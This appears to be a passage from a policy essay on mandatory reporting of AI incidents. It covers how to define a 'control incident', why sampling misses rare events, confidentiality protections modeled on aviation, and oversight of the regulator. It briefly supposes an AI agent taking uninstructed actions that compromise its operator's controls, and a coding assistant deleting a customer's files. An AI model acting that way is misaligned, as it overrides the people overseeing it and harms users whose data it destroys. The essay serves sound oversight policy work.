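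Both halves need a shared definition of an incident. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026, which defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anybody outside the company. Under this definition, a company could not leave out an event merely because nobody was hurt. The guidance defines near misses separately.

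Publishing a company's total could discourage confidential reporting, because managers have a reason not to file if every report raises the count. For common errors, the regulator could avoid this by basing the total on a random sample of conversations that outsiders grade. Sampling won't work for rare events. If a serious incident happens once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Totals for serious incidents will have to come from the companies' own reports, backed by penalties for concealment. The regulator could publish near-miss totals only for the industry as a whole, so that reporting a near miss wouldn't hurt a company's standing.

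Confidentiality could also protect a careless company from the people it harmed. To prevent this, the law could keep the report out of court but still allow the underlying facts as evidence, as it does for aviation accidents. If a coding assistant deleted a customer's files, the customer could still demand the logs.

The public would also have to trust the regulator to read the confidential reports it receives. New York's agency overlooked most of the problems in audits that were already on public websites, and it might do no better with reports that outsiders can't see. Legislators could have an independent inspector review a sample of these reports each year and publish how many the regulator had followed up on.
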